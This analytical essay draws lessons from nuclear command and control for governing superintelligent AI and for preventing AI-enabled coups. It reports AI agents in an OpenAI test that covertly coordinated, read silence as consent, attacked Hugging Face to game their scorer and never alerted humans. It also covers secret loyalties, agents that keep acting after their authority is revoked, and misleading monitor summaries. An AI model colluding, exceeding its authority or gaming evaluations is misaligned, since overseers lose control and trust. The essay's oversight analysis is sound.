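Suppose a hacker has a 1 percent chance each year of taking over an undivided force. If the force were split into ten parts, each with the same risk, the chance of losing at least one would rise to nearly 10 percent, but the chance of losing six or more would be about one in five billion. The second figure holds only if the parts fail independently. If a tenth of the risk came from a flaw in software that all ten used, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in a thousand. Buying the parts from different suppliers would therefore matter at least as much as dividing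 the force.

Dividing the force doesn't restrain a commander who can give orders to all ten parts, and it may even make him safer. Rulers who fear coups have often split their armies, as Saddam Hussein did with his Republican Guard, so that no general commanded enough troops to overthrow them.

Only the remaining group, soundness of command, deals with bad orders from the top. To achieve it, Torges suggests either requiring more than one party to agree before the force acts or letting the systems lower down refuse orders on narrow grounds, such as illegality.

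### Why commanders resist the third group

Torges expects the adoption of these safeguards to depend on whom they serve. Authentication and containment protect the commander's control against hackers and misaligned systems, so a commander has good reasons to adopt them. Checks on whether orders are sound constrain the commander, who usually has to agree to them before they take effect.

Nuclear history fits this explanation fairly well. Generals resisted coded locks, which constrained them, but Kennedy could order locks for the weapons in NATO because he outranked them. A safeguard seems to have decent prospects when someone who outranks the people it constrains can impose it. Nobody outranks a president in the chain of command, so Congress would have to require a second signature, and the president could veto the bill.

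The head of an AI company is easier to constrain, at least in principle, because a board can dismiss him and a legislature can regulate him. It may also be easier to win support for limits before people know who will command a superintelligence, because they then have a selfish reason to want limits on whoever does. They lose that reason once the commander is somebody they trust.

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic is an example of this resistance. Anthropic had barred its model from use in lethal autonomous weapons and in the mass surveillance of Americans. According to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, the Pentagon insisted on using any AI it bought for whatever "lawful purposes" it chose, and Anthropic's efforts to overturn its exclusion have had mixed results. Under the Pentagon's wording, the department's own lawyers would be the first to decide what was lawful, and commanders will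 accept a legal limit much more readily if they also get to interpret it.

### Maness's proposals from a career in nuclear command

Rob Maness, a retired US Air Force colonel, wrote nuclear war plans and served in the Pentagon's command centre. In a September 2026 opinion piece for Townhall, he argues that policymakers should borrow from all of nuclear policy, including deterrence, arms control and non-proliferation as well as command and control. His command proposals apply to the most dangerous systems, such as models that could design biological threats or run cyber campaigns by themselves. He wants a named human to remain accountable for what these systems do, audit trails, dual control where the harm is irreversible, thorough testing before deployment, and the legal power to shut a system down.

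He rejects a government monopoly on advanced models, like the one states had on the bomb, as neither possible nor compatible with a free economy. He doesn't want to leave control to the companies either, and warns against depending on systems that their executives, who "do not answer to the American people", could switch off.

Naming an accountable human stops a commander from blaming the machine. As Maness puts it, "'The model recommended it' is not a chain of command." But it doesn't constrain that human beforehand. It is compatible with sole authority, and Maness counts the concentration of authority among the lessons of nuclear policy.

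Maness doesn't specify whether dual control would apply to the commander. In the American nuclear system, it applies to the launch crew but not to the president. If AI policy copies that arrangement, two engineers will have to agree before either can misuse the system, but the president will still be able to misuse it alone.

Limiting dual control to irreversible harm seems wise, because people who approve things all day stop paying attention. Military Times' *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. An operator had to confirm its actions as a safety measure, but the machine halted so often with obscure error messages that operators got used to pressing P to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted it repeatedly without knowing that each restart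 gave the patient another overdose. Three of the six overdose accidents were fatal. A second operator would probably have got used to pressing P too.

Somebody must also decide which orders count as irreversible. If the commander decides, he can describe a risky order as routine and give it alone. If the system classifies orders, it can mistake an irreversible order for a routine one and skip the second approver without anyone noticing.

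Audit trails have a similar weakness. A record of every order deters a commander only if someone he doesn't control will read it and can act on it. A president who could classify the log, or a chief executive who could delete it, would have little to fear. Sending a copy of each order to a court or legislative committee as it is given would make the record much harder to suppress, though the record would still reveal a bad order only after it had been given.

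The power to shut down an AI system has to cover every process the system has started. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the suspension, but an agent to which the system had delegated part of the work keeps changing shipments through another service. The article therefore calls for defence programmes to prove under stress that they can revoke authority from every delegated process, that independent records confirm the revocation, and that people can keep essential functions going without the AI.

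A real case at the UK's AI Security Institute went better than the imaginary one. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, and the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse were off. When staff detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, they ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. This is encouraging, but they were monitoring an experiment on machines they controlled, which is easier than stopping a system that has spread through an army.

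A shutdown switch held by the commander protects his control over the machine. It constrains him only if someone else can use it against his wishes. The manufacturer could hold the switch, but Maness objects to that arrangement. A court or a committee of legislators would be a better choice, provided that the switch could stop the system while leaving hospitals and power stations running.

### Two-person access to model weights

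Some AI companies say they already use a version of the two-person rule for access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere and try to remove its safeguards. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI described requiring approval from several parties for access to the storage that held its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) listed two-party authorization for access to weights among more than a hundred security controls.

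The rule mainly guards against theft. A hacker who takes over one employee's account, or a dishonest employee acting alone, still needs a second person's approval. The rule protects less against two people who conspire, or against an administrator who can change the approval system. Anthropic did not claim at the time that its policy would stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights.

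A missile crew's two-person rule covers the launch itself. The AI companies' two-person rule covers access to a model's weights, which is closer to guarding a weapons store. It therefore offers almost no protection against a chief executive, who can give the model orders without moving its weights. He could also tell the security team to change the list of approvers. To bind him, the rule would have to cover the model's instructions, its retraining and the use of versions without safeguards, and at least one approver would have to be someone he couldn't dismiss.

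### Chips that need a licence

Researchers have also designed a lock for the chips that run AI. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The chip never has to be connected to the regulator. The regulator signs each licence cryptographically so the owner can't forge one. The chip's built-in software checks the signature and keeps a record in secure memory so the owner can't use a licence twice. Another feature stops the owner from reinstalling older software that lacks the check.

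Petrie thought manufacturers might be able to add this to some existing chips through a software update. Someone with the right equipment could still physically attack it, but attacking thousands of chips this way would be expensive and unreliable.

Someone who stole licensed chips could use them only until the licences ran out. But someone who copied the weights could run them on any chips that didn't need a licence, unless the developer had also encrypted the weights so that only approved chips could read them. Licences also control how much computing the owner can do but not its purpose, so a regulator who suspected a coup would have to stop everything on those chips, including legitimate work.

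Unlike the companies' two-person rule, a licence can bind a chief executive, because the regulator can refuse to renew it. It doesn't bind a head of state who controls the regulator. Requiring several independent bodies to sign each licence would fix this in principle, because licences expire automatically and the commander would need the bodies' continuing cooperation. But each body would then have some power to disable the system, which an enemy might exploit by bribing or attacking them.

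The table shows whom each measure would stop.

| Measure | An outside thief or hacker | One dishonest insider | The head of the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed orders | Yes, unless they get the key | Yes, unless the insider has the key | No |
| Dividing the force | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Only if the head can't command all the parts |
| Two-person access to weights | Makes theft harder | Yes, if acting alone | No |
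| Chip licences | Stolen chips stop working; stolen weights may run elsewhere | Only where misuse needs more licences | Yes, if the issuer is independent of the head |
| Shutdown power | Once somebody notices | Once somebody notices | Only if somebody else can use it |
| Second signature on orders | Makes forgery harder | Makes misuse harder | Yes, if the head can't choose or dismiss the other signatory |

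### Recommendations against AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from a danger that most of these measures neglect, which is that AI could help a small group seize power. It identifies three ways this could happen. An AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leader. AI systems could have secret loyalties, so that a system that appears to serve the state actually serves the executive who had it trained. And a few people could have exclusive access to unmatched AI abilities, such as weapons design or strategic planning.

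The online summary *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt such a coup, and warns that one could happen even in established democracies. Most of these are people an ordinary security system is meant to serve.

Several of the recommendations would constrain the commander. Davidson and colleagues want developers to write rules against helping with coups into the documents that specify how a model should behave, and into their contracts with governments. They want independent groups to test whether models follow those rules, and auditors to look for secret loyalties in the models, the training data and the code. They also ask for security strong enough to stop a company's senior executives from planting such loyalties or getting hold of a model without safeguards, which is much stronger than two-person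 access to weights as companies have described it.

They recommend that governments let no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies buy their systems from several suppliers. This applies Torges's containment to the top of the hierarchy, where it does bind the commander. It is also the hardest recommendation to reconcile with the American constitution, which makes the president commander in chief of all the armed forces. One compromise would leave the president in command of the whole force abroad but require someone else's consent before he could use most of it at home. That consent would need to come from outside the executive branch, since he can dismiss his own officials.

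They also recommend sharing powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that nobody has exclusive access. As with predelegation, each additional group that can use a dangerous capability might misuse it or have it stolen. The risk seems much smaller if legislators, courts and auditors get a version with its safeguards intact, since they can use it to check what the government's systems are doing and don't need the ability to design weapons for that.

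### The case for one commander

Accountability is probably the best argument for concentrated command, because if five people share command, each can say that he relied on the other four. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* points out that a soldier who receives an order is answerable for carrying it out, whereas an AI agent is not. Its author has commanded dozens of agents since 2023, but only as a hobby, using them on home computers to search for underpriced hardware. The article concludes that human commanders must take responsibility for every authority they give such agents and every risk that follows.

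That is a drawback, but a signed record of who approved what would make each approver personally answerable. Accountability also comes after the event, so it depends on a commander expecting to face voters, a court or a court martial, and it restrains him least when he is using the system to escape them.

The argument from speed is narrower, for the same reasons as in any emergency that lasts only minutes. Torges accepts that a force of obedient machines under one human would act with extraordinary speed and coherence, but the same machines would carry out a corrupt order just as quickly.

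Voters elected the president, which is a strong argument against giving a veto to someone they didn't elect, such as the chief executive of an AI company or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Maness's complaint about executives who don't answer to the public is fair, and it also applies to the engineers who write a model's grounds for refusal. But the president's election is not an argument against a veto held by other elected officials. It is also a weaker argument when an order would interfere with the next election, because a mandate that comes from elections can't justify ending them.

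### The president as the only guardrail

President Trump argued more bluntly for concentrated command. By 14 September 2026 he had rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026).

An elected president can guard against company executives, who might otherwise command the most capable systems with little public oversight. But the statement offers no protection from a president who is neither strong nor smart, or from a strong and smart one who wants to stay in office. It amounts to sole authority over AI, and that authority would pass to every later president, including those Trump's supporters would least want in command.

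Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

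The accord could bind a chief executive to some extent. An outside auditor might discover that he was using a model for his own purposes, and a board committee willing to confront him could stop him. Both checks depend on the company continuing to take part in the accord, and a chief executive who controls his board could probably ignore the committee.

The accord doesn't bind the president, who chooses the official who will oversee it. If a board committee objected to something the president wanted a model to do, the accord would give the committee no legal ground for refusing. Congress could require the auditor by law and have it report to both parties' leaders as well as to the company. Legislators would then learn about a dangerous use of AI by the executive branch, but they would need a separate power to stop it.

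## Where the comparison fails for a system that acts continuously

Nuclear forces can require a second person to approve a launch, because the launch is a separate event that waits for somebody's decision. An AI system may act all day on instructions its commander gave weeks earlier, so there may be no obvious moment to ask a second person for consent.

### More actions than people can review

The United States has used nuclear weapons in war twice, both times in August 1945, so a president could personally approve every nuclear strike and still have time for other duties.

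AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, act far more often. In July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of them in parallel for a set of tests. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.)

Suppose 30,000 agents work for one commander and each takes one consequential action a minute. Together they take 43.2 million actions a day. A reviewer who spends a minute on each can check 480 in an eight-hour shift, so checking them all would require 90,000 reviewers a day, or 180,000 if every action needs two approvals.

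One action a minute is a guess, and it may be too high for actions that matter. But a minute is very little time to judge anything complicated. At a smaller scale, human review of code has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure whether human oversight keeps pace as AI takes over AI research, because the existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not show it.

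Humans don't have to review every action, just as a president doesn't approve each shift change in a missile capsule. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of its own agents, in which software engineering made up nearly half of the agents' actions through the company's public interface. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit before it reaches anyone. If only one action in a thousand needed a human decision, 90 reviewers could handle the 43,200 that came up each day. The number of actions therefore doesn't rule out human approval, but it does require someone or something to pick out the one in a thousand that needs it.

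### No safe default

A missile that receives no order stays in its silo. An officer who doubts an order can wait, and unless the country is under attack, waiting does little harm. Negative control relies on this, because locks, codes and second keys all work by preventing action.

A system running a power grid has no safe default when its commanders disagree. It may do damage if it carries on, but hospitals may lose electricity if it stops. The same difficulty came up with instructions that expire, as Britain's letters of last resort do when a new prime minister replaces them.

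OpenAI has had to choose a default for its own research. After some of its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, it tightened its rules on who can stop a run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The timer on a Minuteman missile also allows at least 30 minutes, but the launch apparently goes ahead if nobody intervenes. OpenAI's rule favours stopping, which is sensible for an experiment because a pause wastes little more than time and money. For air traffic control, stopping might be the more dangerous choice. Thirty minutes is also a long time for software. At the rate in the example, 30,000 agents would take 900,000 actions before the deadline.

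Engineers can make stopping safer. A grid could fall back on a simpler automatic controller, and staff could practise running it by hand. A stop order could also block new projects while leaving essential services running. These measures are worthwhile, but they get harder to maintain the longer the AI works well, because the people who remember how to do the job retire and nobody wants to pay for idle equipment. A nuclear state doesn't have this problem, because its missiles provide no everyday service that would need replacing.

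### Broad orders leave most choices to the system

An American launch order selects an option that planners prepared in advance, and the crews choose neither the target nor the time. A commander who ordered a superintelligence to keep the electricity supply stable through the winter would leave hundreds of decisions to the system. It could buy gas, cut off factories, put off maintenance at a nuclear plant, or break into a foreign pipeline company's computers to find out what it plans to charge.

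In that sense, every broad order is predelegation. Eisenhower's officials took more than two years to write instructions for six or seven commanders, and he still worried about how somebody might read them. The commander of a superintelligence could issue several orders that broad in a morning. Narrower orders would help, but a commander who specified every step would have to do most of the work he wanted the system to do.

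People who run large organisations routinely leave details to their subordinates. A minister who orders a hospital doesn't choose the bricks, and a builder who discovers that the site belongs to someone else will normally ask before digging. This works because subordinates share a rough idea of what is off limits and ask when they reach it. Replacing them with machines removes that protection unless the machines also ask.

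### What the agents at OpenAI did without asking

The clearest evidence on whether agents ask comes from July 2026 and is not reassuring. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had instructions to attack a program using only one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible as set, 30 to 40 percent of them by the test developers' estimate.

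About 1,200 agents found one another through a shared store of software and turned it into a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could trick it. The attack gained them nothing, because they had long since worked out the answers that would have earned them a pass. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got those answers.

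Records that METR's investigators later read show that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This contradicts an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the agents may not have thought of the attack as cheating. A search of about 1,300 records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

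The agents did ask each other for approval. One paused because it thought that attacking an outside company went beyond its instructions. Another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. According to OpenAI, the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. METR describes an agent that announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and took the silence as consent. By 13 July some agents were signing their messages cryptographically because others had begun to worry about impostors. These messages resembled the signed orders that Torges recommends for armies. The signatures could prove which agent had sent a message, but no human had given that agent the authority to command anyone.

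OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. By then Hugging Face had cut the agents off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know what that meant. They rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI allowed the tests to resume. Within about a day the agents were communicating again.

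The incident is limited evidence about superintelligence. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it ran them with weaker safeguards than its products have. The software that monitors agents' reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI says this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also says the instructions and software around its public products can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI worked out both figures itself after the incident. Some agents also refused to take part.

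These agents also disobeyed explicit limits in their instructions, where an obedient superintelligence might have stopped. And no commander ordered the attack, so it isn't evidence of how a system would respond to a bad order from the top. But it does expose a weakness in every kind of approval rule. Requiring two OpenAI executives, or ten, to approve any attack on another company would have made no difference, because no agent ever submitted a request.

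### When the commander's adviser is the system itself

A president learns of an attack from satellites and radars, and gets advice from people with their own careers and opinions. The commander of a superintelligence might get the warning, the options, the forecast of what each would do and the later report of success all from the superintelligence itself.

This matters even if no machine lies. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present systems could cause a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots and overwhelming them with information in a crisis. Slovic studies how people judge risk, and the article relies on an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner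 and spare the remaining American troops.

Among respondents who read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the war. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 percent, among those who read that it would kill 2 million, twenty times as many. When all respondents later saw the two strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent, apparently because 100,000 deaths looked moderate next to 2 million.

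Slovic and Lin stress that respondents had accurate casualty figures throughout. So an adviser that never said anything false could still change a decision by choosing which options to present. The size of the effect is uncertain for leaders, who have more at stake than survey respondents, and some of the change may have come from asking the same people twice. The general finding fits the decades of research that *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reviews on how small features of the context affect people's choices. Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, adds that mental shortcuts become especially troublesome in a crisis, when information is incomplete.

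The machine may also be biased. In a study at King's College London, three language models played out simulated nuclear crises. Nuclear signalling, which includes threats, occurred in 95 percent of them, though Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* opens by describing this as strikes. None of the models chose to surrender or de-escalate. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained until the researchers gave it a deadline, and then it escalated sharply. This is weak evidence about the advice a commander would get today, because newer models have since replaced all three, and the models in the study played leaders instead of advising them. Still, if deadlines do push a model's advice toward escalation, they would do so when the commander has the least time to look for a second opinion.

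One could reply that presidents have always depended on other people's summaries. Nuclear practice also suggests that a commander could have human analysts, or a second AI from another developer, check what the first AI reports, much as American officers check satellite data against radar data.

Checking what a superintelligence is doing while it runs may be difficult. Three people spent six days at OpenAI for METR's report on the July incident. Most of the agents' records were far too long to read, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing to have AI agents read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Their summaries were often written from the point of view of the agent they described, and could make malicious behaviour look innocent. The investigators caught no lies but said they might have missed some. They had OpenAI's help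 and were studying a system of roughly human ability after it had been switched off, whereas a commander would have to check a far more capable system while it was still running.

Dividing command gives little protection against misleading reports unless the holders have separate sources of information.

### Copies and altered versions

A stolen warhead leaves an empty space on a rack, and building a second one requires more plutonium or enriched uranium. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The thief may also remove the copy's rules about who can command it, including any requirement for two approvals.

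After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage, and even its own researchers could not use it. This is about as close as software comes to locking a bomb in a vault, but it works only if there is no other copy.

Software also changes, sometimes in ways that nobody ordered. In one training run that contributed to that research model, OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as training went on. Tests that two commanders accepted in January might therefore reveal little about the version they command in March. Even when the model stays the same, the instructions and software around it can matter enormously, as the hundredfold difference suggests. A technician who can edit those instructions may have more practical power over the system than a commander who has to make requests through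 the proper channel.

Copying has advantages too. Engineers can keep an old version and go back to it, or give a thousand copies the same doubtful order in a sealed test to see what they do. Nobody can test a president or a missile crew like that. Nuclear states have also coped with the spread of bomb designs by guarding the materials, and guarding chips might work similarly for AI. How long that would work depends on how many chips a dangerous system needs. A state can keep track of a few enormous data centres, but probably not of every machine that could run a small model.

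### A power its holder can use every day

A president who considers a nuclear strike on Russia has to expect one in return. That fear restrains him even though no law does, and it probably explains some of the success that people credit to rules of command. The only holder of a superintelligence might have much less to fear, if the system could defend him against whatever his rivals tried. Hendrycks and colleagues expect those rivals to threaten sabotage before anyone reaches that position, but if sabotage failed, fear of retaliation would no longer restrain the holder.

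The only nuclear precedent for a monopoly is the American one, which lasted from August 1945 until the Soviet test in 1949. During those years, nobody could have answered an American atomic attack in kind. Truman ordered no further atomic bombing after Nagasaki and kept the weapons away from officers who were more eager to use them. This shows that a leader can be restrained without the threat of retaliation in kind. But the evidence covers only one president over four years, when the arsenal was small at first and the country was tired of war.

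Nuclear weapons were also almost useless to him for governing at home, because destroying one of his own cities would gain him nothing. A superintelligence could monitor a leader's opponents, write a different message to every voter and replace officials who might have objected. The Decoder notes that Anthropic has warned of authoritarian surveillance and personalised manipulation. Each such use might be small enough to look like ordinary administration. The whole world would see a nuclear explosion, but if a commander used a superintelligence to tilt an election through a million private conversations, there might be no single act for anyone to veto.

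There may be no monopoly. Several companies build the most capable systems today, and if later systems remain roughly equal in capability, each holder may have to worry about the others. This would mostly protect the holders from each other. The Soviet arsenal deterred American presidents from attacking the Soviet Union for forty years, but it did not protect Americans from their own government.

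This difference seems the most serious for deciding who should command. It strengthens the case for dividing command, because fear of retaliation no longer helps restrain whoever holds it. But it also makes the nuclear way of dividing command less useful, because abuse may consist of many small orders instead of a single terrible one.

### Nuclear command is continuous too

So far the comparison has covered only the decision to launch, but most of the work of nuclear command goes on every day. Crews keep watch, submarines patrol, commanders raise and lower the readiness of their forces, and inspectors check the paperwork. Presidents issue written guidance, which others turn into detailed plans, and rarely decide these things one at a time.

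A commander could govern a superintelligence in much the same way, through standing rules on what it may do, when it must ask and what it must never do. Two or more people could share the power to approve those rules, meeting perhaps a few times a year, with time to read, argue and take outside advice. The system and its reviewers would handle the 43.2 million daily actions, as officers handle the daily running of a missile squadron.

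This is a good reply, and it probably preserves more of the precedent than any other. It has two weaknesses. The first is that a war plan does nothing until somebody orders it, so there is time to find its mistakes, whereas a superintelligence would start acting on a bad rule the day it was given one. The American instructions of 1964 called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever of them had attacked. Johnson changed this in 1968 on his advisers' recommendation. Nobody died from the mistake in those four years, because nobody carried out the plan.

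The other weakness is that nuclear states have divided power least over the work that goes on continuously. Nixon needed nobody's consent for his secret nuclear alert of 1969, and an American president issues nuclear guidance alone. The precedent is therefore useful for its layers of written guidance, planning and review, but it offers no tested example of several people jointly controlling them.

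### Approval only for irreversible acts

A fairly natural proposal is to let the system handle ordinary work under standing rules and to require joint approval only for actions that nobody can undo and for changes to the rules themselves.

Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions would cut the workload. If one action in 10,000 is irreversible, people would have 4,320 a day to approve. With a perfect filter to sort the actions, nine reviewers could handle the work, or eighteen if each action needs two approvals. A more realistic filter might miss 1 percent of the irreversible actions and wrongly flag 1 percent of the others.

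| What people review | Actions a day | Reviewers needed for two approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 43.2 million | 180,000 |
| Irreversible actions, with perfect sorting | 4,320 | 18 |
| Irreversible actions, with 1 percent sorting errors | About 436,000 | About 1,800 |

A government could afford about 1,800 reviewers. But 99 of every 100 actions they reviewed would be harmless, and people who approve harmless requests all day soon approve everything. About 43 irreversible actions a day would also go ahead without anyone seeing them.

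Two commanders who carefully considered 20 requests a day would see only about one in 2 million of the system's actions. Officials would have to approve the rest, so their independence from the first commander would matter nearly as much as the second commander's.

The July incident is a useful test of the proposal. The earliest entry that OpenAI found on an improvised message board, from 12 May, was a request for a missing file. No sensible filter would have sent that to two executives. Gaining access to a server is also reversible in a narrow sense, because the owner can remove the intruder. A rule limited to irreversible acts would have applied only when the agents copied private data, which was far too late because they had already been at work for days.

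It would be better to also require approval whenever a system is about to gain access, money or computing power that its rules don't already grant. This fits the spirit of the proposal, because by gaining them the system would in effect be changing its own standing rules.

Small actions that add up are harder to catch. A leader can withdraw any one of a million misleading messages, but can't undo the election result they produce. Orders that each move one company of soldiers are routine, but together they can bring the whole army to the capital for a coup. It would help to limit totals, such as how many people a system may contact about politics or how many troops it may move before it needs fresh approval. The limits would need to cover all copies of the system combined, or the commander could divide the work among them.

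Joint control over the rules also has gaps. A retrained model can interpret the same rule differently, so retraining would have to count as a rule change. A second approver also adds little protection if neither approver understands the situation. When OpenAI let its tests resume in July, a second signature would probably have made little difference, because the people handling the security incident had not understood what another team saw in May.

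### Who decides what is irreversible

Whoever decides whether an action is reversible can skip the second approver. Letting the commander decide defeats the purpose of having a second approver. Letting the system decide means trusting the system that the approvals are meant to control, which in July would have meant trusting agents that treated silence as consent.

A legislature could list irreversible actions in advance, such as killing people, destroying records, releasing an organism, or handing control of infrastructure to another system. The list would be public and hard for one person to change, but it would miss actions nobody had thought of, and a superintelligence would presumably take many of those. An independent body could decide doubtful cases, with each action treated as irreversible until the body ruled otherwise. In an emergency, when delay is the irreversible choice, having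 a second approver on call would be better than letting the commander act alone.

Auditors could look for irreversible actions that the filter missed. Suppose 100 auditors each check 480 randomly chosen unflagged actions a day. Together they would check about 0.11 percent of the total, so on any given day they would have roughly a 5 percent chance of finding at least one of the 43 irreversible actions that slipped through. Over a month, the chance rises to about 77 percent. They would probably discover the fault and get the filter fixed, but only after some 1,300 irreversible actions had gone ahead without approval.

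It therefore seems better for people to do most of the sorting beforehand, by deciding what the system can reach, than to rely on classifying each action as it happens. If the system cannot delete a country's backup records unless two officials each supply a key, nobody has to judge whether a particular deletion is irreversible. A coded lock works this way, and this is probably the most useful idea to borrow from nuclear practice here. But the agents in July obtained access that nobody had given them. A lock on a warhead only has to keep people out, whereas these locks would also have to stop the system itself from getting around them.
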